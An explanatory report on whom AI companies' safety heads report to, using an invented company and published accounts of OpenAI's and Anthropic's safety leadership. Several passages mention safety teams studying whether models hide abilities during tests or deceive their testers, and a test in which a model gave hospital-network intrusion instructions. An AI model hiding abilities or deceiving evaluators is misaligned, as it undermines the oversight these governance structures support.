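# Who the heads of AI safety report to inside AI companies, and what it changes

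## What a reporting line decides

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people whose main job is to make those models safe. They test a model for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, train it to refuse harmful requests, build the filters and monitors around it, and study whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The safety head is the most senior of these people, whatever their job title.

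A reporting line connects an employee to the manager who sets the employee's goals, pay and resources and can dismiss them. A safety head may report to the chief executive, to the research chief (the executive who runs model research and training), or to an executive in charge of products, legal affairs or policy. A safety head may also have a second line to the board, a standing right to report to the directors without going through the manager. Each step up the chain is a layer, so a safety head whose manager reports to the chief executive is two layers below the chief executive.

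Safety work competes with the company's other work for researchers, computers and time before a release. When the two conflict, the reporting line largely determines who chooses between them.

### The powers of a manager

A manager's most ordinary power is to set goals. A safety team can spend the next quarter building filters for a product that launches in May, or on the slower work of studying whether the next model could deceive its testers. The manager can usually stop the slower project without forbidding it, by leaving it out of the results that count at the end of the year.

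A manager's power over appointments, dismissals and pay affects safety work less visibly. An employee may soften a report without being asked because they know who will write their next review. The choice of safety head also shapes the work for years, since someone with a background in model training will probably look for different dangers than someone who spent a career on fraud and abuse.

A safety team at an AI company needs computing power as well as staff and money, because safety tests and experiments on a large model can require the same chips as training. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists computing power along with people, money and information among the resources that those responsible for risk must receive.

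The manager can also decide whether the safety head attends the meeting that sets a launch date, and how early the safety team sees results from a training run. A safety head who learns of a release after the date is set can still object, but has little chance to change the design.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) lists ways that managers misuse these powers against internal auditors, the employees who check a company's controls. Managers may hand over information late, restrict access to people and records, cut the budget until the auditors cannot do their job, try to narrow work that the board has already approved, or press the auditors to suppress or change a finding. Managers could interfere with safety testers in much the same ways.

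For safety work these powers add up to three effects, and one arrangement can do well on one of them and badly on another.

- **Project choice:** who decides what the safety team works on.
- **Escalation:** how a concern travels upward. The escalation route is the path by which a safety concern reaches someone with authority to act on it, and each manager along the way can pass the concern on, shorten it, delay it or stop it.
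- **Protection of resources:** who can take people, money or computing power away once the plan is agreed. A ring-fenced budget is one that a manager cannot move to other work without a higher approval.

### One title, two managers

At Tarnbrook, an invented company, the Vice President of Safety leads forty people and reports to the chief executive. In April the company moves her under the research chief. Her title, salary and team stay the same, and an outsider reading the company's website wouldn't notice the change.

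In May her team proposes six months of work on whether Tarnbrook's models hide abilities during tests. The research chief weighs the proposal against his training schedule, whereas the chief executive would have weighed it against everything else the company does. The research chief may well understand it better than the chief executive would have, but he also has other work for the same people, and he approves half of it.

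In July, nine days before a release, a test shows the new model giving workable instructions for breaking into a hospital's network. The head of safety tells the research chief, who has been her boss since April. He thinks the test is unrealistic, and the chief executive learns of it from one line in a summary he wrote. When she reported to the chief executive, she would have delivered the news herself. In September, a training run falls behind, and the research chief temporarily moves a third of the safety team's chips to it. Before April, he would have had to ask her for them as a peer, and the chief executive would have settled any disagreement.

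The move also has an upside, because her team now attends the research chief's weekly meetings and sees the next model months earlier than before.

Suppose Tarnbrook also has a rule that no model ships without her signature. The rule gives her formal authority over releases, and the April move doesn't change that. But the person waiting for her signature now sets her pay and might replace her with someone who signs faster. Conversely, a safety head can report to the chief executive and still have only a right to advise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' published safety policies, describes a safety advisory group at OpenAI that makes recommendations, while the company's leadership can decide without it.

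A head of safety may also have informal access to the chief executive. If the Vice President founded Tarnbrook with him and they still have dinner on Sundays, he will hear about the July finding by Sunday, whatever the organization chart looks like. Such influence is real. Several practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) said their concerns were heard because of their own seniority. But the Vice President's influence ends when she leaves, because her successor inherits only the reporting line.

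### Functional and administrative reporting

A company can split a manager's powers over an employee. One body can approve the person's mandate, appointment and budget (functional reporting) while someone else manages them day to day (administrative reporting). The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards prescribe this split for the head of internal audit, who reports functionally to the board and usually administratively to an executive.

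| Power | Board (functional) | Executive (administrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and plan of work | Approves both | Gives views on the mandate |
| Appointment and removal | Authorizes both | Gives views |
| Budget and staffing | Approves the budget and resource plan | Handles the administration |
| Pay and performance review | Gives views | Runs the process |
| Access | Meets the head of audit without executives present, at least once a year | Helps to open records and people to the auditors |

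Management still largely decides pay, so even a head of audit with strong backing from the board has some reason to keep an executive happy.

The IIA considers it best for the head of audit to report administratively to the chief executive. A head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer, for example, may have to audit the treasury, which the chief financial officer runs. The IIA classes this as a possible impairment of independence, but accepts a reporting line below the chief executive if the company adds safeguards. A safety head who reports to the research chief and tests the research chief's models is in much the same position. The IIA's standards cover only auditors, so a company that wants this split in reporting for its safety head has to write the terms itself.

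### The Three Lines Model

Reporting lines concern who holds power over a person, while the Three Lines Model divides up the work of handling risk. The first line is the people who run the business, who own its risks and manage them. The second line is specialists who help, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and report to the board. Because a "line" in this model is a role, someone can work in the second line without having a second reporting line to the board.

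The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how an AI company could fill each role. He gives responsibility for the risks to the people who lead research projects and products, and ultimately to the executives above them, such as a chief scientist or chief technology officer. He reasons that those closest to a risk should manage it, and that sharing the responsibility among several executives often dilutes it. The risk management team and the legal and compliance team are the specialists who challenge them. He puts a chief risk officer above the risk management team, who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The auditors report to the board, an arrangement Schuett (2023) argues for at length in *Frontier AI developers need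 an internal audit function*.

The technical safety team has no obvious place in this scheme. Schuett thinks it could take on second-line duties, but he observes that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he tentatively advises companies against giving them those duties.

A safety team can do both first-line and second-line work in an ordinary week. On Monday it trains a model to refuse requests for help with making a pathogen, which is first-line work because the team is designing and running a control. On Thursday it tries to break the refusal and reports on whether the refusal is strong enough for release, which is second-line work. If the refusal breaks, the team has to report its own failure while working to the same deadline as everyone else.

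The IIA allowed for such mixtures in its 2020 version of the model, in which the lines are roles and one team, or even one person, may hold both. It also warned that second-line roles are never fully independent from management, whatever their reporting lines. A new version replaced that text on July 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Under the new version, as Mims (2026) summarizes it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, specialists support the business while keeping "sufficient organizational separation" to spot patterns and emerging risks. How much separation is sufficient remains a matter of judgment. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the risk management writer Norman Marks raises the same puzzle about information security departments, which operate controls and also challenge other people's.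 He doubts that the revised model would change any board decision.

The European code is stricter. It is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The code has four responsibilities that closely match the three lines plus the board. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks. At least one other executive supports and monitors the risk work, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. Small and medium-sized companies get a lighter version. A company that follows the whole pattern counts as having met this part of the code, though it may show compliance in other ways. A research chief who was also the chief risk monitor would break the pattern. It is less clear whether the monitor could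 report to the research chief, because the rule limits what the monitor runs but doesn't specify who manages the monitor. The pattern does require the monitor to belong to the executive management body, so a very junior placement would be hard to defend.

None of this shows that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study in any industry of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey he cites, 75% of internal auditors said their organizations followed the model, but that is evidence only that it is popular. AI companies have also published little about who holds which role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that dedicated risk executives were uncommon, and the median company scored 20% on risk governance, a category that includes decision-making roles, internal oversight and audit. The scores are based on documents, so a company with good practices but a sparse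 written policy would score badly.

### Independence and closeness

A research chief is responsible for producing a better model quickly. If the safety head reports to the research chief, the manager who wants the release also manages the person whose findings may delay it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest across the whole company, because developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging when their own systems are too risky to release. One result it names is pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. The paper proposes independent outside auditors as the remedy. Having the safety head report to the chief executive doesn't remove the conflict, since the chief executive wants the launch too, but it gives the decision to someone who is also accountable for the company's legal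 risk, dealings with regulators and reputation.

Finance has seen a related problem. Schuett collects criticisms of the Three Lines Model, including that second-line staff sat too close to the people making profits and picked up their taste for risk, and that they often lacked the skill to challenge what those people were doing. More distance might fix the first problem but would probably make the second worse.

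A safety team far from the work tends to find things out late. Schuett also reports the criticism that second-line staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them. An independent team can also do good work that nobody adopts. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) followed a separate innovation team in a large Norwegian financial company through 18 interviews and several weeks of observation. Autonomy helped the team develop its AI system, but adoption then depended on a permanent product team with different priorities and a different schedule, in another part of the office. The study covers a single company and does not concern safety, but a safety team faces a similar handover when it gives a new safeguard to a busy product group.

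*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in American technology companies. Many had set up review steps, documents and tools, but products changed much less. The interviewees had no authority over the product, depended on support from leaders and on personal relationships, and clashed with product teams over features and launch dates. They made progress mainly when they could present a concern as one of regulation or product quality, and other concerns tended to be dropped. The study did not compare reporting lines, and the interviewees' weak authority may explain its results as well as their place in the reporting line does. An independent safety head with no authority over the product could have the same difficulties.

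One solution is to split the safety team, so that the people who build safeguards stay in research and the people who evaluate those safeguards report to another manager. The evaluators then need a written right to see training results and test data, because the people who hold that material work for the head of research.

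## How to find out who a safety head reports to

When an AI company announces a senior appointment, it may describe the job at length without naming the person's manager. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), for example, explains what Mark Chen would do as the new chief research officer but not whom he reports to. Outsiders therefore have to work out a reporting line from several sources, which often differ in age and quality.

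### Six steps

1. List everyone with a safety role, whatever the title. OpenAI alone has had a head of safety systems, a head of preparedness, a head of mission alignment and a head of ethics. Then pick out the safety head by seniority and main job. Keep people who have left on the list, with the date, because old articles go on naming them. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) shows how fast a list can age: by mid-August 2026 the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and the former head of mission alignment had all gone.
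2. Find each person's manager. The words to look for are "reports to". An executive who announces an appointment, or who "works closely with" the new safety head, may not be the manager.
3. Count the layers up to the chief executive, and write down the evidence for each link separately. Good evidence for the bottom link doesn't make up for a guess further up.
4. Look for a second line to the board. The best evidence is a committee charter or a policy that gives the safety head a right to meet directors without their manager. A committee with power over releases is weaker evidence, since it may hear about a release only from the executives who want it. Fortune (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel that can halt OpenAI's releases. That doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety head can go to the panel directly.
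5. Date each finding by when it was true, and separately by when someone published it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026, but its evidence stops on June 3. It therefore describes OpenAI before the reorganization of that July.
6. Mark what is unknown, and what kind of unknown it is. "Not public" should mean that someone searched the policies, filings and press coverage and found nothing. A question that nobody has looked into needs a different label, as does a link that someone has inferred from job titles.

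### Which sources to trust

The first documents to check are a company's written safety policies and securities filings, because errors in them can have legal consequences. California's law SB-53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Policies tend to describe posts and procedures, so a reader may learn that a company has a risk officer but not who manages that officer. The same study found that many of these policies leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Securities filings concentrate on directors and top executives, so they may not mention a safety head several layers down. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI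 had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and outsiders can't read a confidential filing until the company makes it public.

Staff memos seen by reporters come second. A memo that gives employees a new manager is good evidence because they will act on it. Most readers get the memo second-hand, though, and the retellings can disagree. In July 2026, WIRED reported on internal messages about a reorganization at OpenAI. The Next Web quotes a sentence by Chen about integrating safety work with model development and places it in his note to employees. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes the same sentence as a statement Chen gave to WIRED. The difference matters because companies write press statements for the public, not as instructions to staff. Readers can check the original WIRED report to see which is right.

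A third source is organization charts compiled by journalists. The Information, a technology news site, sells one for Anthropic that was last updated on May 18, 2026, and covers 64 people at a company of about 3,000. Only subscribers can see the management part. The free part shows seven directors and five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. All twelve appear under the heading "Board of Directors", so a reader could mistake the trustees for directors. The full chart is a reporter's reconstruction, and a reorganization after the last update could make it wrong.

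Company statements rank fourth, mainly because the company chooses which question to answer. If a spokesperson names someone's manager on the record, that is strong evidence for that one reporting line. The titles in such statements are less reliable. Press reports in July 2026 called Saachi Jain the interim head of safety systems at OpenAI, and in August a spokesperson called her "our head of safety". She may have been appointed permanently, or the spokesperson may have just shortened her title for a journalist. Journalists also make mistakes. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* calls Denise Dresser the company's chief financial officer, but she ran revenue.

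Job advertisements, the fifth source, describe a post before anyone holds it, usually in flattering terms. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the work feeds directly into decisions on whether and how to release new models. That wording describes influence but doesn't specify who decides. The most useful information in an advertisement may be that the post is vacant. SiliconANGLE traced this vacancy back to mid-2024, when OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the work. Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting, so the work had no permanent head. Someone who knew only OpenAI's published preparedness policy would probably have assumed that somebody was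 in charge of the work full time.

Former employees rank last as a source on who a safety head reports to, although they may be the best source on how the reporting line worked in practice. They know whom they reported to, but only up to the day they left. Some have grievances, and others have signed agreements not to criticize the company. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta in its index for actively enforcing such an agreement. Former employees' public statements are also often about something else. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. That remark is about priorities and doesn't identify the manager who set them.

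This order is only a default. A spokesperson who names the safety head's manager is more useful than a policy that names nobody.

### OpenAI's preparedness team in August 2026

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and worked on ways to contain the danger. In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with one owner for biological risk and another for cyber risk.

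OpenAI denied the report on August 18. A spokesperson told The Next Web and Engadget that the preparedness team still existed. Its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement (models that help build better models) all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Engadget understood this to be the only change.

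In both accounts, specialists lead the work on each subject. The two sides disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team, but neither defined the word, which could mean a group with a common plan and budget or simply several people with the same manager. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a view of all the work, while OpenAI implied in its answer that Jain does. An outsider could try to settle this by asking who signs a risk assessment that covers all three subjects, and who can move staff between subjects.

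The retellings also conflicted. Engadget's article referred to staff cuts, while Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. After the denial, Engadget apologized for inaccurate information. The Next Web left its article unchanged but put OpenAI's response above it, admitted it should have asked for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both pages read differently on August 19 than they had on August 17.

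Jain's name is the most useful detail in the dispute for tracing the reporting line. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. In July, Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, was leaving, and The Next Web, following WIRED, said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new Vice President of Research and Safety. Gizmodo, also following WIRED, placed Jain "under Glaese".

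The evidence for who is above Glaese is weaker. The Next Web and Engadget describe Chen explaining the reorganization, which suggests that Glaese reports to him, but neither calls him her manager. A newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, does so explicitly. The claim that Chen reports to Altman is an inference from Chen's title and from Altman's announcement of it.

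| Link | Best evidence | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject leads to Jain | OpenAI's statement to Engadget and The Next Web | August 18, 2026 | Documented by the company |
| Jain to Glaese | Gizmodo and The Next Web, following WIRED | July 2026 | Documented in the press |
| Glaese to Chen | *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* | July 2026 | Weakly documented |
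| Chen to Altman | OpenAI's announcement of Chen's post | March 24, 2025 | Inferred from titles |

If all four links hold, Jain is three layers below Altman and the subject leads are four. That is the most likely count, but the upper links could change it. A source told Axios that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had become more involved at every level of the company by August 2026. Jain would be four layers below Altman if Chen reported to Brockman, and only two if Glaese reported directly to Altman.

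The count also depends on who counts as the safety head. Glaese outranks Jain and has safety in her title, but she also runs research. Jain better fits the description of someone whose main job is safety, and OpenAI calls her its head of safety. If Glaese is chosen instead, the safety head is two layers below Altman and reports to Chen.

"Reporting to" in a press statement may mean less than a full reporting line. For example, a biology lead could answer to Jain for risk assessments (functional reporting) while a research manager decides the lead's pay (administrative reporting). Engadget's articles also don't name Scandinaro's manager, so we can't tell whether the August change moved preparedness work closer to the chief executive, further from him, or neither.

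### Seven companies

To repeat these steps for other companies, a researcher first has to choose which chief executive to count from. Google DeepMind has its own chief executive, but it is also part of Google, which has another. A safety head there could be one layer below DeepMind's chief executive and two below Google's, so a useful record gives both numbers. The same choice arises at Alibaba Cloud, which is also part of a larger group.

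Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its policy on catastrophic risk. This officer counts as the safety head only if the post is their main job.

In the table, "open" marks a cell that still needs a search, and the answer may well be public. The last column gives the evidence for the OpenAI row and, for the other companies, a starting point with a date.

| Company | Safety head | Manager | Layers to the chief executive | Line to the board | Source and date |
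|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese | Probably 3 | A panel can halt releases; Jain's access to it is open | Engadget, August 18, 2026; Gizmodo, July 2026; Fortune, November 2, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Open; check the Responsible Scaling Officer | Open | Open | Open | The Information, May 18, 2026: chart of 64 people |
| Google DeepMind | Open | Open | Open | Open | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 3, 2026: advises adding an executive risk officer |
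| Microsoft | Open | Open | Open | Open | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025: policy mentions a role close to a risk officer |
| Meta | Open | Open | Open | Open | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 3, 2026: advises ways to audit the safety policy |
| xAI | Open; reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team | Open | Open | Open | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 3, 2026 |
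| Alibaba Cloud | Open; check both the Qwen model team and the group's security team | Open | Open | Open | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 3, 2026 |

The OpenAI row is current as of August 18, 2026. OpenAI announced one change to its safety leadership in July and confirmed another in August, so anyone using the row later should first check for a newer announcement. The evidence for the panel's power over releases is older, from November 2025.

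The entry for xAI also needs care. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but xAI did not answer the survey that fed into the index, and a company that publishes little can look the same from outside as one with nobody working on safety. The index credits Alibaba Cloud's safety work to both the team behind the Qwen models and the Alibaba security team. The company may therefore have two senior safety people with different managers, and the first step of the procedure should list both.

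### What outside graders measure

Published grades look like a quicker way to find out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 index, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their scores.

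OpenAI scored 2.28 overall on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Its six letter grades give nearly the same score.

| Area | OpenAI's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | C | 2.0 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | 2.3 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | C | 2.0 |
| Information sharing | B- | 2.7 |

These add up to 12.6, and dividing by six gives 2.10. OpenAI's score is 2.28, and the 0.18 difference probably comes from rounding, because the index seems to round letter grades down. It gives OpenAI a C overall, although 2.28 is closer to a C+, which is worth 2.3.

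OpenAI could rearrange its whole safety leadership, including who reports to whom, without much effect on that score. The governance area has four indicators, one on the company's structure and mandate and three on whistleblowing. A separate indicator, risk governance, is one of four in the area on safety frameworks. If every area counted equally, and so did every indicator in that area, risk governance would make up one twenty-fourth of the total. Going from an F to an A on it would then raise OpenAI from 2.28 to about 2.45. These figures are rough because reviewers can choose their own weights.

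The index also draws on a survey, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Nine of its questions fall under "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams". One is about how far the company has put its published safety policy into practice. Google DeepMind replied that it had fully implemented the policy's requirements. But the index recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, because it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both can be true, because a company can fully implement a policy that doesn't specify who decides.

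Another question is about emergencies, and one of the possible answers is a written response plan with a named incident commander and staff on call around the clock. Z.ai selected that answer. OpenAI chose "other" and described response leads and on-call rotations. These answers help in judging whether someone will respond at any hour. But an incident commander's authority may last only as long as the incident, and the answers don't show who that person reports to the rest of the year.

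*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* comes closer to covering reporting lines. Its 65 criteria include whether a company's policy provides for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on that item for describing a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

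If such an item is one of six that count equally in their category, it makes up 16.7% of the category score. Anthropic's 75% on the item then adds 12.5 percentage points to its category score (0.167 × 75), and Microsoft's 25% adds about 4. The difference of about 8 points reflects how fully each company has described a post. It would be the same if Microsoft's officer reported to the chief executive and Anthropic's was three layers below theirs.

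A score based on documents can also miss a change of manager. At Tarnbrook, the invented company, the safety head moved from the chief executive to the research chief in April. If Tarnbrook's policy provides for "a senior executive responsible for catastrophic risk" and that text doesn't change, the company gets the same score in May as in March.

The study is still worth opening early in a search because it comes with the reasoning and the company policy quotation behind each of its 780 scores. A reader can go straight to the passage on the risk officer and check whether it names the officer's manager.

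## Safety heads who report to the chief executive

A safety head who reports to the chief executive usually attends the meetings where the company sets launch dates and divides up money and chips. At Tarnbrook, before the April move, the Vice President of Safety attended these meetings every Monday. When the head of products asked to bring a launch forward from June to May, she could answer immediately that the tests needed five more weeks. If she had been two layers further down, she would not have heard about the new date until Tuesday, after the meeting.

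A safety head who reports to the chief executive can also give him her findings unfiltered, and the research chief is her peer. But if she sends six pages of test results and the chief executive lacks the time or background to judge them, he may forward them to the research chief and ask whether they are serious. The research chief then interprets the results much as he would have as her manager, although she can at least reply.

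Reporting to the chief executive protects a safety head least when the chief executive is the one who wants to go faster. She can take a dispute with the research chief to the chief executive, but only the board can overrule the chief executive, and she may have no right to approach it. For example, a chief executive who has promised investors a launch in May would decide whether her objection should delay it, and he also sets her pay.

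The chief executive may also be too busy. Giving twelve direct reports half an hour each would take six hours a week. A research chief with five direct reports could give a safety head much more time and would need less explanation.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, lists six duties for the RSO:

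1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources.
5. Receive and address reports that the company may have broken the policy.
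6. Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The second duty is the strongest, because it gives the RSO a power of approval, while many safety heads can only advise. The fourth is weaker than it sounds, because the RSO oversees how resources are allocated, but the policy doesn't protect a minimum number of staff or chips from reallocation by other executives.

The RSO and the chief executive also jointly approve the company's risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The company's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft. Anthropic then asks other employees to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders too. The drafters may revise the report in response.

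The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, along with the internal feedback and any outside feedback. An employee who thinks a test was too easy can therefore raise that objection with the chief executive even if the drafters reject it. The two executives decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy requires the approval of these bodies only in certain cases.

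METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on models that automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more of its employees about how they use its models and give them more finely graded answer choices.

The policy gives the final decision to both executives but has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. Either can apparently block approval by withholding it. The governance section also has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO. If the chief executive can do so alone, they could get around a veto by replacing the RSO.

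Another limit is that the reports don't follow the release calendar. Anthropic can launch a model between two reports, though it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the current version of the policy, considers it an advantage that a report's contents can't block a release. The second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique, accepts that this makes the reports more likely to be honest, but adds that readers then have to trust the other checks on a release. One of those checks, the RSO's approval under the second duty, takes place inside the company.

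### The founder who leads science

The policy doesn't name the RSO. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who remained chief technology officer. NeuronFeed's undated profile, *Jared Kaplan*, still lists Kaplan as both chief science officer and RSO. Both sources are second-hand and might not show a recent change. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a better place to check because it has a section on changes to governance and review.

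The policy doesn't name the RSO's manager either, so Kaplan's manager is harder to establish. Kaplan is chief science officer and approves reports jointly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he probably reports to Dario Amodei, but that is an inference from titles. He could instead report to Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board, and the RSO would then be two layers below the chief executive. The policy lets employees report suspected violations to the RSO or to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO", which implies that some executives may report to the RSO and supports the view that the role is senior.

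Kaplan doesn't fit the definition of a safety head very well, since he has another large job. AI Productivity mentions that Anthropic was hiring someone to lead responsible scaling in October 2024. Whoever does that work full time may fit the definition better, and would be one level further below the chief executive if they report to Kaplan.

Being a founder helps Kaplan's influence as RSO. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, a company organized by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, but it will not vote on the directors whom the Trust elects. A chief executive can't easily treat one of the other six founders as an ordinary subordinate, and a founder who refuses to approve a model has less reason to fear for his career.

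A founder also has a lot of money at stake. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes people whose wealth depends on the company that the RSO may have to slow down. An employee on a fixed salary would lose less from a delayed launch, but might be fired for causing it. It isn't clear which of them would be freer to object.

Leading science creates a different problem, because as RSO Kaplan approves models that come out of research he helps to direct. He does know what the tests mean and can probably tell when a result is weak, which a lawyer or finance executive in the role might not. If his science post includes responsibility for research, he couldn't be the risk monitor under the European code's pattern, though Anthropic could give that role to someone else. McCandlish also held a senior technical job while RSO, so the overlap predates Kaplan's appointment.

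The combination has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An RSO who wanted to stop could point to that rule, but now has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but that freedom supports the RSO's case much less than an obligation would.

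Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others go on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the earlier commitments, considers them a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

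The first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic abandoned commitments on which other people may have relied, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This matters for the RSO's role because the RSO and the chief executive both apply the policy and propose changes to it, subject to the board's approval. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes were minor and some strengthened outside review, but an RSO who can help rewrite a rule is less bound by it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely. If he is right, a founder serving as RSO is checking other members of the group that runs the company.

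### What Anthropic's record shows

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often argues for caution himself. On November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needs to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He also admits that Anthropic's strategy has a tension, since the company has more power to pull others toward safer practices when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field.

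The pause shows that a chief executive can make a costly decision for safety, and a safety head with direct access is well placed to argue for one. Because the chief executive announced this pause himself, it isn't evidence of what happens when the RSO wants to stop and the chief executive doesn't. The pressure to move quickly also remains. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

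The August risk report is a better test of whether joint approval leads executives to hide bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure that it had run contractors' exchanges with its models without filters against biological weapons for eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Two executives who wanted a flattering report would have had good reason to leave out the unfiltered exchanges and soften the risk estimate.

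Still, eleven months is a long time for filters to be missing at a company whose RSO oversees its safeguards. It would help to know when he found out. If he knew early, his access to the chief executive didn't get the filters switched on, but that access couldn't have helped while nobody had told him about the problem.

### OpenAI before March 2026

At OpenAI, the safety team reported directly to the chief executive, Sam Altman, until March 2026. Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, data centers and raising capital. The safety team moved under the research chief, Mark Chen.

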